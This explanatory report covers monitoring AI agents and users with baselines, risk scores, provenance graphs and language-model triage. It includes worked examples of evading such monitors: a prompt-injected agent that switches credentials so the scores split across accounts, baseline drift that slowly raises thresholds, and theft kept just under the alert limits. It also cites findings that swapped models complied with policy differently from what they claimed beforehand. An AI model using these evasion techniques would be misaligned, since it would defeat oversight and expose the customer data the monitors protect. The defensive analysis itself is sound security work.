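A newer score from Splunk runs from 0 to 100 and covers seven days. A detection counts for more if it rarely fires for the user being scored, if it rarely fires for anybody, and if its past alerts mostly turned out to be real. One part of the calculation uses only the highest score from each detection, so fifty alerts from one detection add no more to that part than the highest-scoring alert would alone.

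### Baselines for the user, the agent and the organisation

The complaint agent's low score of 2 came from a baseline that mixed everybody's work together. A detection system at Salesforce does not rely on such a baseline alone. It keeps a baseline for each user, each agent and each organisation, and scores a session by how far it departs from them. The system watches Agentforce, a platform on which Salesforce and its customers build agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* summarises a March 2026 talk about the system by Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang of Salesforce's security team.

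Suppose the support worker's requests normally lead the insurance company's agent to open 40 files a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The company's staff and agents together open 20,000 files a day, with a standard deviation of 2,000. On the day of the theft, the agent opens 1,000 files, all on the support worker's behalf.

| Baseline | Normal day | Day of the theft | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (files opened for this worker) | 40 ± 10 | 1,000 | 96 |
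| Agent (files opened for anyone) | 400 ± 300 | 1,000 | 2 |
| Organisation (all files opened) | 20,000 ± 2,000 | 20,600 | 0.3 |

Only the user baseline shows the theft clearly, and the company can calculate it only if the logs name both the agent and the user behind each read. Salesforce's early logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it, so the security team had to get the engineers to add both. A scheduled job has no user behind it, so it has no user baseline.

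According to the talk, combining the levels reduces noise because unusual scores are unlikely to occur at all of them by chance. But a rule that required high scores at every level would miss this theft, while one that raised an alert for a high score at any level would bring back each baseline's false alarms.

To protect privacy, the Salesforce team does not read customers' prompts, so the model relies on what agents do with data. It measures how often an agent queries the database in a session, what share of the available data it takes, and whether it accesses fields that agents rarely use or that hold personal details. The team also tried scoring how complicated each query was, expecting thieves to write elaborate ones. It dropped this measure because the agents write the queries, so complexity mostly reflected the agent's design.

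Microsoft Entra takes a narrower approach, keeping a baseline for each agent identity. It flags an agent that accesses an unfamiliar resource, signs in far more often than usual, or tries to use something it has no permission for. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whom Microsoft already considers risky. All of these checks run after the sign-in, and they cover logins and access to resources, not the amount of data the agent reads. If the complaint agent logged in once, as usual, and then took 1,000 files from its usual database, the behavioural checks might not flag this.

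### Predictable and unpredictable agents

Rittinghouse and Huang argued that agents are easier to model than people, because an agent's logic is more constrained than human behaviour. They said scoring each agent within its organisation produced substantially fewer false alarms than scoring users alone. *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a July 2026 paper from Exabeam, which sells UEBA, argues nearly the opposite, that agents change course as they work, so two runs of the same workflow may produce completely different sequences of actions.

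Both companies have products to sell, and neither reports a measurement of how much agents and people vary on the same task. Their claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different agents and different measurements. Many Agentforce agents do one job for one company with a fixed set of tools. An agent that answers questions about deliveries will look up deliveries, whatever the customer writes. Exabeam is describing agents that decide for themselves how to do a task, such as coding assistants, which may edit a web page in the morning and a database script in the afternoon.

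Salesforce scores which data an agent reads and how much, while Exabeam's claim is about the order of the agent's steps. The complaint agent could read the same four tables in every run but in a different order each time. A count-based baseline would work well for this agent, but a sequence model would often raise false alarms.

| Kind of agent | What is likely to be stable | Main difficulty for a baseline |
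|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose agent on a fixed platform | Which data it reads, and roughly how much | A change to its instructions or model can shift everything at once |
| Coding or general-purpose agent | Little beyond its permissions and its user's habits | Each task may need new tools and new data |
| Agent created for one task | Nothing, unless the company pools similar agents | It ends before a baseline exists |

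Exabeam acknowledges the last of these problems. Its detections typically need about 14 days of activity before they can compare an agent with its past, although some need 7 or 28 days and others work immediately. An agent that exists for two hours never gets a baseline, so only the detections that work immediately cover it. Salesforce likewise expects about two weeks of noisy alerts for each new agent. A company could keep one baseline for all agents that do the same job, but this is a form of peer grouping and has the same weaknesses.

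Exabeam's product also treats agents differently depending on how they log in. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, it monitors the person's use of the chatbot, including sudden jumps in the number of prompts. For agents with their own user accounts, it applies the same rules as for employees. Exabeam describes its view of agents that use several credentials as fragmented. Its description of the product gives no evidence of how many attacks the product catches.

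### Shared identifiers and the missing run

A risk score adds up points for one user or machine, so the software has to group the events that belong together. The simplest way to do this is to join records that share an identifier, as Graeber did when he used a token identifier to connect an agent's email to the permissions behind it.

Suppose the overnight complaint contains a prompt injection. The agent follows it, starting under the support worker's login and later switching to a shared key it finds in a configuration file. Four detections write findings to the SIEM, and the alert threshold is 100.

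| Time | Event | Account in the log | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:09 | A run starts outside the worker's usual hours | Worker's login | 20 |
| 02:14 | The agent opens a file unrelated to the complaint | Worker's login | 25 |
| 02:16 | The agent uses the shared key for the first time | Shared key | 30 |
| 02:17 | Customer records go to an unfamiliar outside address | Shared key | 35 |

If all four entries contain the run identifier and the SIEM adds up points by run, the total is 110 and the alert fires. If the identifier is missing, the SIEM adds up points by account instead. The worker's login gets 45 and the shared key gets 65, so no alert fires, although every detection worked and every event is in the log.

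Raising the scores for privileged accounts still does not trigger an alert, because multiplying every score by 1.5 brings the two halves to only 67.5 and 97.5. Splunk's rule of three tactics also misses the attack. The events could count as initial access, collection, credential access and exfiltration, which would satisfy the rule if they all belonged to one account, but each account shows only two of these tactics. The company could lower the threshold to 60, but it would then get an alert for every account that collected 60 points from harmless events in a day.

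The threshold also works only with the formula it was set for. Google Cloud's formula, with its fraction set to 0.2, would give the four linked events 35 + 0.2 × (20 + 25 + 30) = 50 points. A security team that switched to Google Cloud's product and kept its threshold of 100 would miss the attack even if all four events were linked correctly.

Agents often use more than two credentials. Exabeam describes an agent that appears as "API_KEY_12345" in a code repository, "svc-agent-bot" in a database and an email address in the mail log. Exabeam's software treats these as three separate entities and cannot reliably link them without further information. The company says it is still working on this, and meanwhile advises customers to standardise the credentials their agents use and add agent identifiers to their logs.

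### Order and attack stages

When identifiers are missing, the software can link events by how close together they occur. Exabeam groups detections into a case if several occur within a set period and together exceed a risk threshold. But closeness in time is weak evidence that events are related in a company where hundreds of agents are active every minute, and this method fails to link an attacker's steps when they are a week apart.

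An intruder normally has to get in before collecting data and collect it before sending it out, so findings for one account that follow these stages in order look more like an attack than the same findings in reverse. A Sentinel feature in preview helps with this by merging related log entries into a single description of who did what to whom and labeling it with ATT&CK tactics.

The order of events alone doesn't prove that they are connected. An employee's late login, a colleague's large download and an agent's routine email can match the sequence of an attack by coincidence. Better evidence would show that something passed from one event to the next, such as a file that one program wrote and another then opened.

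### The graph in HOLMES

Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018) built a detection system, *HOLMES*, around that idea. It reads an operating system's records of its own activity, which are far more detailed than a SIEM's usual logs, and builds a provenance graph from them. Each node is a program, file, network connection, area of memory or user. Each edge is an action, such as a program reading a file, and points in the direction that information flowed.

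The graph grows by millions of events a day, so HOLMES searches it using rules that describe steps attackers commonly take. Most of these rules have prerequisites. For example, a program reading a password file counts as suspicious only if the graph contains a path to it from an earlier event that looked like a break-in. An administrator can therefore read the same file without matching any rule. In five days of records with about three million events, HOLMES flagged 86 suspicious steps.

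Paths in such a graph can be misleading, because almost everything on a computer eventually becomes connected to everything else. For example, an attacker takes over a web server, which writes an error to its log file. An administrator later opens the log in a text viewer. Information has flowed from the attacker to the viewer, but the viewer has nothing to do with the attack.

Milajerdi and colleagues filter out such links by calculating a "path factor", the smallest number of separate programs an attacker would have to take over to control the whole path. If the web server starts another program, the path factor is 1, because the attacker already controls the web server. It is 2 for the program that displays the log, because the attacker would have to break into that program as well. They accepted path factors up to 3 in their tests, so this link would still have passed, but longer trails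 through unrelated programs would not.

HOLMES also learns what normal programs do. A web server reads the password file once when it starts, which is harmless even though it matches a rule for suspicious behavior. Ignoring all such reads would let an attacker who controlled the server read the file again unnoticed. HOLMES therefore records how many bytes normally flow from the file to the server and ignores the match only while the total stays below that amount.

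The remaining steps form a smaller graph, which HOLMES scores over seven stages of an attack. Each stage takes the value of its most severe step: 2 for low, 6 for medium, 8 for high and 10 for critical. A stage with no matching step has the value 1. HOLMES raises each value to a weight that grows slightly with later stages, from 1.1 to 1.7, and multiplies the results:

score = S1^1.1 × S2^1.2 × S3^1.3 × S4^1.4 × S5^1.5 × S6^1.6 × S7^1.7

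In one test attack, a user visited a malicious website with an outdated browser.

| Stage | What happened | Value | Value raised to its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial compromise | The browser saved a malicious file, which then ran | 10 | 12.6 |
| Foothold | The attacker opened a command shell | 6 | 8.6 |
| Privilege escalation | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Internal reconnaissance | The attacker ran commands to inspect the machine | 8 | 18.4 |
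| Lateral movement | Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Completing the mission | The attacker sent out a confidential file | 8 | 27.9 |
| Covering tracks | The attacker deleted the malicious file | 6 | 21.0 |

The attack scored 1,163,881, while a similar attack without the last stage scored 55,342, so one medium-severity step at the end multiplied the result by 21. If the scores had been added instead, that step would have contributed only a few points. Multiplication gives much higher scores to activity that spreads over many stages, and Milajerdi and colleagues chose it because it separated attacks from normal activity better than the sums they tried.

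The alert threshold was based on recorded attacks, in which the highest harmless score was 338 and the lowest attack score was 608. It was raised to 1,378 for a live trial to account for lateral movement, which the single-machine recordings could not contain. The attack that scored 608, which had stopped before doing any damage, would have fallen below the live threshold.

HOLMES depends on unbroken links even more than a risk score does. If the graph lost the connection after the attacker opened the shell, the inspection of the machine, the theft and the deletion would not meet their prerequisites. They would disappear rather than form a second, smaller case, and the score would stay at about 108. Milajerdi and colleagues note that an attacker could try to cause something like this by breaking in at several points, which leaves separate graphs with no flow of information between them.

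### Provenance graphs and AI agents

For the complaint agent, a provenance graph would have a big advantage over adding up points by account, because it connects actions through the program that performed them, whichever credential each one used. If the agent runs on a company server, the same program reads the complaint, finds the shared key and sends the records out, so the graph could rejoin the halves worth 45 and 65 points even without a run identifier.

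But the agent program may also run for weeks and handle hundreds of complaints. The graph would then connect the malicious complaint to everything the agent did afterwards for other customers. Milajerdi and colleagues mention earlier systems that deal with long-running programs by dividing their activity into smaller units. An agent's runs would be obvious units, so the run identifier is also useful for keeping unrelated events apart.

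The operating system's records, like an endpoint sensor's log, cover only what happens on the machine, so they miss an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud. A company could build a similar graph from cloud logs, with accounts, tokens and files as nodes, but those logs often lack the shared identifiers it would need.

HOLMES also sometimes raised false alarms when system administrators logged in remotely from untrusted addresses. It treated everything they did in the session as one suspicious chain, and some of these chains crossed the alarm threshold. Agents could make this problem worse, because an agent that connects from a vendor's servers and runs administrative commands would look much the same. Milajerdi and colleagues suggest a special rule for login programs, so that an authenticated session doesn't automatically count as untrusted. This rule would also make it easier to miss an intruder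 with a stolen password.

### Triage by language model

Linked events reach the security operations centre as a case that somebody has to interpret. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, explain that junior analysts usually sort the incoming alerts, dismiss the false ones and pass the rest to more experienced colleagues, who investigate in depth. Because the sorting is monotonous and there is a lot of it, companies have started to give it to language models.

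Salesforce has built one such system for its own security team. Levi explains in *How Salesforce Built an AI Security Agent for Autonomous Threat Triage* that the alert and its case file did not contain enough information for good decisions, so the agent also needed log entries and the written guidance that analysts follow. Giving it all the logs was impractical because the searches were slow and sometimes timed out. Instead, the agent decides what information it needs, and separate automation software runs a narrow search and returns only the relevant entries.

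The agent investigating the 110-point case might receive the four findings and ask for the worker's shift schedule, the trace of the run and any earlier use of the shared key. If the company stores message content, the trace would also include the sentence in the complaint that told the agent in that run to send out customer records.

The output usually includes a verdict or a priority, with some explanation. At Salesforce, several agents review the same case from different perspectives, and each decision gets a confidence score. Exabeam's product summarizes each case, lists the most important evidence and recommends what to investigate next. In the Agentforce system, a language model receives the measurements behind an alert and explains in plain English why the session was unusual. The team chose a simple detection method, based on distance from the baseline, so that the explanation could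 match the actual calculation, and accepted that a more complex method might have been more accurate.

A language model can write a fluent explanation that contains invented details. Ma and colleagues list this among the main risks of using language models on logs, because it can mislead people during an incident. A useful summary would therefore cite the log entries behind each statement, so that an analyst can check whether the shared key was new to this agent.

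Before Salesforce deployed its triage agent, the team ran it on old cases and compared its decisions with those of human analysts. People still handle the cases where the agent has low confidence, and analysts spot-check a sample of its automated decisions. This helps only if the confidence scores are reliable, because a case that the agent wrongly closes with high confidence will reach a person only if it happens to be in the sample.

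Salesforce does not yet leave the response entirely to software. Levi describes selective automated action as future work that needs strong safeguards, since blocking the wrong account could stop an employee or a whole system from working. The Agentforce team plans to end a session or revoke its token automatically if the session is extreme enough, but only after exercises in which colleagues attack the system. Its detections also run in batches, with a delay of 12 to 24 hours, so the insurance company's records would have left the network long before anybody could stop the run that began at 02:09.

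A person's decision can also change what the software flags later. In Entra, an administrator who reviews a risky agent can confirm that it is compromised, which sets its risk to high and can trigger a policy that blocks it. Marking the agent as safe clears the risk and tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. Dismissing the risk also clears it, but the system can still flag similar activity later. A busy analyst may see little difference between the last two, but marking an agent as safe because it had a good reason to read unusual data once could hide a later theft.

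Splunk's newer risk score has a similar loop, because it gives less weight to detections whose past alerts were often false. If a language model wrongly closed a series of cases as false alarms, and the company stored its verdicts alongside those of human analysts, the detections behind those cases would lose weight. The next attack of the same kind would then score lower, and if its score fell below the threshold, neither the model nor a person would review it.

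## What theory says about the limits of anomaly detection

A better formula can improve an anomaly score, but it can't change the fact that attacks are rare, unusual events are often harmless, normal behaviour changes, and an attacker may know what counts as normal. Each of these problems has at least a partial remedy, usually with drawbacks. The insurance company's figures below are fictional, like the earlier ones.

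### Rare attacks

A detection's precision depends heavily on how common harmful events are. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, derived it from Bayes' rule:

P(harmful | alert) = P(alert | harmful) × P(harmful) / P(alert)

The left side is the precision. On the right, P(alert | harmful) is the detection rate, d, and P(harmful) is the base rate, b. Alerts come from both harmful and harmless events, so with a false-alarm rate of f the rule becomes:

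precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company's logs contain 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are harmful. A detector that flags 99 percent of the harmful events and 1 percent of the harmless ones raises about 20 real alerts and 10,000 false ones, so about 0.2 percent of its alerts are real. Catching every harmful event would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 100,000 harmless events would leave only 10 false alerts a day, and with perfect detection about 67 percent of alerts would be real. With 70 percent detection, 58 percent would still be real, so the share of alerts that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

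The 20 harmful events come from Axelsson, who imagined a site with a couple of dozen users and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten log records. Axelsson acknowledged that these numbers were guesses. The precision an analyst needs was also a guess, because nobody had studied it in security. Research on operators of power stations and paper mills, though, suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm that was wrong half the time.

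Tests of detectors often hide the problem because researchers include many attacks in their test data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16 and 86 percent of the test samples. One detector they trained had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a randomly chosen attacked run higher than a randomly chosen harmless run about 88 percent of the time. If attackers hijacked 2 percent of runs, only 7.6 percent of its alerts would be real. If they hijacked 0.1 percent, only 0.4 percent of its alerts would be real.

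*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs whose precision was at least 97 percent on test data in which 87 percent of runs were failures. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would be 25 percent if one run in twenty failed and 6 percent if one in a hundred did. The paper recommends setting the threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle, since precision on the test data is a poor guide to precision in use.

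### Scoring accounts and chains

The usual reply is to score whole accounts or attack chains instead of single events. This raises the base rate if harmful events are concentrated in a few accounts. If each account produces g events and each affected account produces h harmful ones, the share of affected accounts is g / h times the share of harmful events.

Suppose the million events come from 10,000 accounts with 100 events each, and the 20 harmful events come from two of them. The base rate for accounts is then 2 in 10,000, ten times the base rate for events. A detector that flags accounts, with the same 99 percent detection rate and 1 percent false positive rate, would raise about two real alerts and 100 false ones a day. Precision rises from 0.2 to 2 percent, and analysts read about 100 alerts instead of 10,000.

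Grouping records does not always raise the base rate. Axelsson also counted records in blocks of ten and assumed that each intrusion filled one block, so the share of harmful blocks equaled the share of harmful records. Axelsson accepted that an impostor using a stolen account would probably affect many more records, but thought the original calculation still applied to fast attacks that leave few traces.

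The company could also score each account once a month. If the intruders used two different accounts every day, 60 of the 10,000 accounts would be affected by the end of the month, and precision would be about 37 percent. But some alerts would arrive a month late, and the software would be unlikely to keep the same detection rate because it would have to recognise 10 harmful events among an account's 3,000.

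Linking events into chains helps because it combines evidence. If two detections with those rates check the same 10,000 accounts each day and their errors are independent, both will fire on about two affected accounts and one harmless one. Precision is then about 66 percent, up from 2 percent with one detection. But real errors are rarely independent, as in the example of the employee working late from a hotel abroad.

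*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* considers the same problem for users instead of events. So few users are hackers that even a user flagged by a good system may be more likely innocent than not. Acting on every alert is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the system useless, so the paper proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting for more evidence should improve precision, but it gives a real attacker more time.

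### Many tests at once

UEBA software tests many measures for each account, such as the number of files opened, the hour of the first login and the amount of data sent. If the insurance company has 10,000 accounts with 50 measures each, and each measure crosses its threshold by chance on one day in 1,000, the software will raise 10,000 × 50 / 1,000 = 500 chance alerts a day.

To reduce this to one a day, the company would need thresholds that each measure crosses by chance only once in 500,000 days. If the measures follow a bell curve, the threshold rises from about 3.1 to 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. The support worker, who opens an average of 40 files a day with a standard deviation of 10, would trigger an alert at about 86 files instead of 71, so a thief could open about 15 more a day without triggering one.

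Two months of the worker's history is too little data to check whether such a strict threshold works as intended. The company could pool all its accounts, which together produce 500,000 days of data in 50 days, but it would then have to assume that activity varies in the same way on every account.

Requiring several oddities before flagging someone can protect innocent people much less than it seems to, and a risk score that adds up findings works on a similar principle. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows why. Suppose a system has 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person with a probability of 0.5 percent. The probability that an innocent person matches 15 particular indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But a system that flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag about 226 of every million innocent people,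 because each person matches five on average by chance.

Under the same assumptions, raising the threshold to 20 matches would flag only about one innocent person in three million, but it would also miss attackers who match fewer. The calculation treats the indicators as independent, but in practice one business trip could match many of them.

Repeated tests also cause false alarms within a single agent run. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) examines a monitor that checks each of an agent's calls for a leak. If the monitor flagged 5 percent of calls and the flags were independent, about 69 percent of runs would contain at least one. The actual figure was 59 percent because flags clustered in the same runs. A company that stopped an agent at the first flag would therefore interrupt most runs.

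One remedy is to set the threshold for the run as a whole. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false-alarm risk as the probability that a monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. To keep this risk at 5 percent over a run of 20 independent calls, the monitor can flag only about 0.26 percent of harmless calls. This stricter threshold will usually miss more harmful calls.

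### Unusual events that are harmless

To judge whether an unusual event is evidence of an attack, an analyst needs to know how common it is in attacks as well as in normal activity. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two:

likelihood ratio = P(event | attack) / P(event | normal activity)

Suppose one harmless session in 1,024 involves a new type of browser, and one in 1,024 involves sending customer records to an unfamiliar address. Both events have a surprisal of 10 bits, so they get the same anomaly score. If attackers use new browsers exactly as often as everyone else, a new browser is no evidence of an attack. If a quarter of attacks send records to an unfamiliar address, that event is 256 times as common in attacks as in harmless sessions. The anomaly score misses this difference because it depends only on how common each event is in harmless sessions. Estimating how common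 an event is in attacks takes examples or descriptions of attacks, which anomaly detection is meant to do without.

Sommer and Paxson made a broader version of this argument in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper about detecting intrusions in network traffic. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding meaningful things that are new. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary email, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and treats everything else as suspicious. This works only if the training data covers everything normal, and network traffic is too varied for that.

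They also pointed out that mistakes do more harm in security than in many other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but every false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can be very expensive. Even a correct alert leaves what they called a "semantic gap". The software reports that activity differs from the baseline, but the analyst needs to know what the difference means for the organisation. For example, a university may allow file sharing that a company forbids, although the traffic looks the same.

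Abbasi and colleagues' results fit this argument. Their test data included "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. The detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 39 percent of these but only 12 percent of ordinary harmless runs, although its training data had included attacks. If 2 percent of runs were attacks, about 12 percent of the runs it flagged would be attacks when all the other runs were ordinary, and about 4 percent when they were all hard negatives. A company whose agents often do odd but legitimate work should therefore expect a higher false alarm rate than the detector has in a test on routine tasks.

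### Harmful events that look normal

Suppose the insurance company's complaint agent regularly emails claim summaries to customers. In one run it confuses two customers with the same surname and sends one of them the other's medical details. The agent had permission to open the file and to send email. The file's type and size and the time of the email are all ordinary. So is a recipient the agent has never written to before, because most complaints come from new people. The email is harmful only because the file is about a different customer from the one who received it.

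The software could catch this mistake if the log included a field showing whether the recipient was the customer named in the file. If the recipient and the customer match in 9,999 of 10,000 emails, a mismatch has a surprisal of 13.3 bits and stands out. But somebody has to think of that field before the mistake happens, just as they would with a rule. Once the company has the field, a rule that blocks every mismatch is simpler than a baseline and stops the email before it is sent.

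Adding context can reduce both kinds of error, but no list of fields covers every way an authorised action can be wrong. An agent might send the right file to the right customer after the customer has withdrawn consent, or pay a genuine invoice twice.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using anomaly detection to pick a narrow threat and explain why their measurements should reveal it. A count of files opened is a sensible measurement for detecting bulk theft by a support worker, because the thief has to open many files and the worker's job does not require it. The same count is useless for detecting misdirected email. Despite doubts about false alarms, Axelsson left open the possibility that only anomaly detection can catch impostors or new kinds of attack.

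### Baselines that follow change

A common way to keep a baseline up to date is a moving average, which mixes each day's count into it:

new baseline = (1 − a) × old baseline + a × today's count

The weight a determines how quickly the baseline adapts. Suppose an agent that prepares policy renewals reads 100 files a day, and the software raises an alert when the daily count is more than 30 above the baseline. The company then gives the agent a second product to handle, and the agent's daily count doubles to 200. With a weight of 0.05, the baseline climbs to 105 after one day and about 110 after two, and the software raises a false alarm every day for 24 days. With a weight of 0.2, the false alarms stop after six days.

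A thief can exploit the same adjustment. Suppose the agent still needs to read only its original 100 files a day, and a thief who can see the daily count takes enough files to bring it to exactly 30 above the baseline. With a weight of 0.05, each day raises the baseline by 1.5 files, so the thief can take 1.5 more the next day. After 100 days the baseline is 250, and the thief has taken about 10,400 files without an alert. The agent could cause a similar drift without an attacker if it gradually read more files than its task required.

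Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort this kind of attack takes. They measured the shift, D, in multiples of the distance between the baseline and the alert threshold. If the baseline is an average with a fixed memory of n data points, an attacker who controls every new point can achieve

D = i / n

after adding i points. A weight of 0.05 corresponds to a memory of 20 days, and raising the baseline by 150 files means a D of 5, so the attack takes 100 days. If the baseline gives equal weight to every day since it began, new points matter less and less, and the shift is at most

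D = ln(1 + i / n)

where n is now the number of days in the original baseline. The effort then grows exponentially with the distance, and the same attack takes about 3,000 days. But such a baseline is also slow to accept legitimate changes.

| Baseline for the renewals agent | False alarms after its work doubles | Days a thief needs to raise the baseline by 150 files |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, weight 0.2 | 6 | 25 |
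| Moving average, weight 0.05 | 24 | 100 |
| Average of all days, starting with 20 | 47 | About 3,000 |
| Frozen | One a day until somebody changes it | Impossible |

The third row makes the average of all days look better than it is, because the baseline covers only 20 days when the agent's work doubles. If the baseline covered 250 days, the false alarms would last for more than two years of working days.

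Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on recorded web requests. In this test, the attacker controlled all the new data and the detector had a fixed memory. The attacker needed to replace at most 35 percent of the original training data to make the detector accept a chosen attack as normal.

An attacker who controls only part of the data can do much less. Kloft and Laskov showed that if the attacker supplies a share ν of the points, the expected shift never exceeds ν / (1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. If 20 renewals agents share one baseline and a thief controls one of them, ν is 5 percent and the thief can raise the baseline by only about 1.6 files. This limit does not apply when each agent has its own baseline, because the thief influences every day's count. The protection also weakens if harmful behaviour spreads to other agents, because ν grows.

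### New models and new tools

People's work usually changes gradually, but an agent's behaviour can change overnight if the company replaces its model. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same role description, memories and standing rules, and tested them in 5,760 runs across 12 regulated fields. Some replacements significantly changed how often the agent complied with policy under pressure, and others had no measurable effect. When asked beforehand, all three models answered that they would comply fully, so questioning the new agent would not have revealed the difference. The study measured decisions in test scenarios, not log entries, so it does not show how far replacing a model would move a company's baseline.

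New tools can cause false alarms even if the agent's purpose stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector that analyzes the sequence of tools an agent uses, hiding tool names to imitate new tools. It flagged 4.5 percent of harmless runs when every tool was familiar and 74 percent when none were. Randomly hiding tool names during training kept the false alarm rate between 5 and 7 percent, but the detector still became worse at distinguishing attacks from harmless runs as more tools became unfamiliar.

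### Frozen baselines, capped updates and resets

The company can keep a frozen baseline from a period it has checked and use it alongside the moving average. With a frozen baseline of 100, the thief in the renewals example could take at most 30 files a day, or 3,000 over 100 days instead of 10,400. When the agent's duties change, the new work will trigger false alarms until someone approves a new reference period.

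A cap on updates is less rigid. The software might let the baseline rise by no more than five files a month without approval, which would allow slow growth in ordinary work but hold a thief to the same pace. In Kloft and Laskov's version, if false alarms exceed a set rate, the system stops learning and reloads an earlier baseline that the company considers safe.

After a known change, the company can discard the old baseline and build a new one. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose this for banks that use AI agents. Their system regularly checks whether the provider has changed the underlying model and, if so, suspends the agent until it has a new, approved baseline. For the highest-risk agents, that baseline needs at least 500 samples of the agent's reasoning. They have tested the approach only in a simulation with 17 agents. In that simulation, a common way of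 setting the threshold, which splits the baseline data in half, flagged about 90 percent of the highest-risk agents whose behaviour had not changed. The cause was a mismatch in sample size, which disappeared when they calibrated the threshold in the same way as the daily test.

Resetting the baseline works only if the company knows about the change. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers of hosted models can update a model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing its version or address. The agent may behave differently while every identifier in the log stays the same. A company could run a fixed set of test tasks each day and reset the baseline if the results shifted. But each reset also starts a new training period, which gives attackers another opportunity.

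All of these methods depend on someone knowing whether a change was intended, which the counts alone cannot show. A record of approved changes to each agent's duties, model and tools would help, because a jump in activity with no matching entry would deserve more attention than one that followed a change approved the day before.

### Attackers who know the baseline

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) showed that an attacker who knows what a detector accepts as normal may be able to disguise an attack so that it does similar harm without raising an alert. They demonstrated this against one published system and said it was unclear how serious the threat would be in practice.

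The argument assumes that attackers can learn the baseline. Wagner and Soto thought this was realistic for standard software because it behaves similarly wherever it runs, so an attacker could study another copy. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that a vendor sells to many companies. A person's habits are harder to learn from outside, but an intruder who can read the support worker's email and calendar could probably guess the usual hours and workload. An attacker who can alter the logs or mislead the triage model may not need to imitate anyone.

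Staying within the baseline slows a thief down, however. Suppose a thief wants 960 customer files and uses the support worker's account, which averages 40 files a day and triggers an alert above 70. If the thief can see the day's count and takes files only until it reaches 70, the theft takes about 32 working days. With the complaint agent's account, which averages 400 files a day and triggers an alert above 1,300, the same theft takes two days. The thief has the same knowledge in both cases, but the agent's baseline lets the thief steal 30 times as many files per day.

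A long theft gives the company more chances to notice other clues, such as a customer's complaint or a login during the worker's holiday. If such clues had a 5 percent chance of exposing the thief each day, the company would catch the 32-day theft about 81 percent of the time and the two-day theft about 10 percent of the time. A higher alert threshold weakens this protection by letting the thief finish sooner. At 86 files, the threshold that limits the company to one chance alert a day, the theft from the worker's account would take 21 days.

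Knowing the average is also not enough to avoid an alert if the thief cannot see what the worker has done that day. Adding 30 files every day would trigger an alert on about half of days, because the worker often opens more than 40. Adding only six would trigger one on fewer than 1 percent of days, but the theft would then take 160 days, and the chance of at least one alert in that time would be about 73 percent.

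The baseline limits the thief's choice of actions as well as the amount. If the worker's account never sends files outside the company, the thief must get them out another way or risk an alert. Wagner and Soto therefore recommended keeping the record of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and suggested that detectors examine the details of each action and whether it succeeded. A small, precise record is easier to achieve for an agent with one job than for a general-purpose agent, whose normal activity may already include opening many kinds of files and sending them to many outside addresses.

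These limits matter much less when one action is enough. A thief who wants one celebrity's medical file needs to open only one of the 40 files the worker would open anyway, and a fraudster may need to change only one supplier's bank details. No threshold on the daily count can catch either without flagging ordinary work. The company would do better to restrict who can open such files and require a second person to approve changes to bank details.

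## Tests on recorded activity of people and machines

How much a detector catches depends on what attackers do, so researchers can't determine it by calculation alone. Instead, they replay recordings of computer activity in which somebody has marked the harmful events, and count what the detector flags. Few such recordings exist, because companies rarely publish their logs and often don't know which entries an attacker caused. Most published results come from a few public datasets.

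### Where the recordings come from

The best-known data on insider threats is synthetic. The CERT division of Carnegie Mellon University generated the logs of an invented company whose employees log in, send email, browse the web, copy files and plug in USB drives. Release 4.2 (r4.2) covers about 17 months and 1,000 employees, 70 of whom are malicious. Release 5.2 has 99 malicious employees among 2,000, and release 6.2 has five among 4,000.

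The labels are exact because the creators inserted the harmful acts themselves. But each insider follows one of a few scripts. In one of them, an employee who has never worked late or used a removable drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. This script suits anomaly detection because the employee's behavior departs from its baseline. An insider whose thefts were already part of the baseline would be a much harder test.

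In 2015, Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published 58 days of logs from its network, with more than a billion authentication events, such as logins. The laboratory marked 749 of these events as the work of a red team, a group that attacks its own organisation as an exercise. The ordinary activity is real, but the laboratory replaced almost all names with codes, and a login doesn't show which files the person then opened. The labels cover only the red team, so a real intruder's activity would count as normal.

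DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Transparent Computing. Several teams built recorders of operating-system activity, and a red team attacked the computers that ran them. The 2018 exercise, E3, produced datasets named after the recorders, including Cadets, FiveDirections, Theia and Trace. The datasets are detailed enough to build provenance graphs like those HOLMES uses. A later exercise, OpTC, recorded hundreds of Windows computers.

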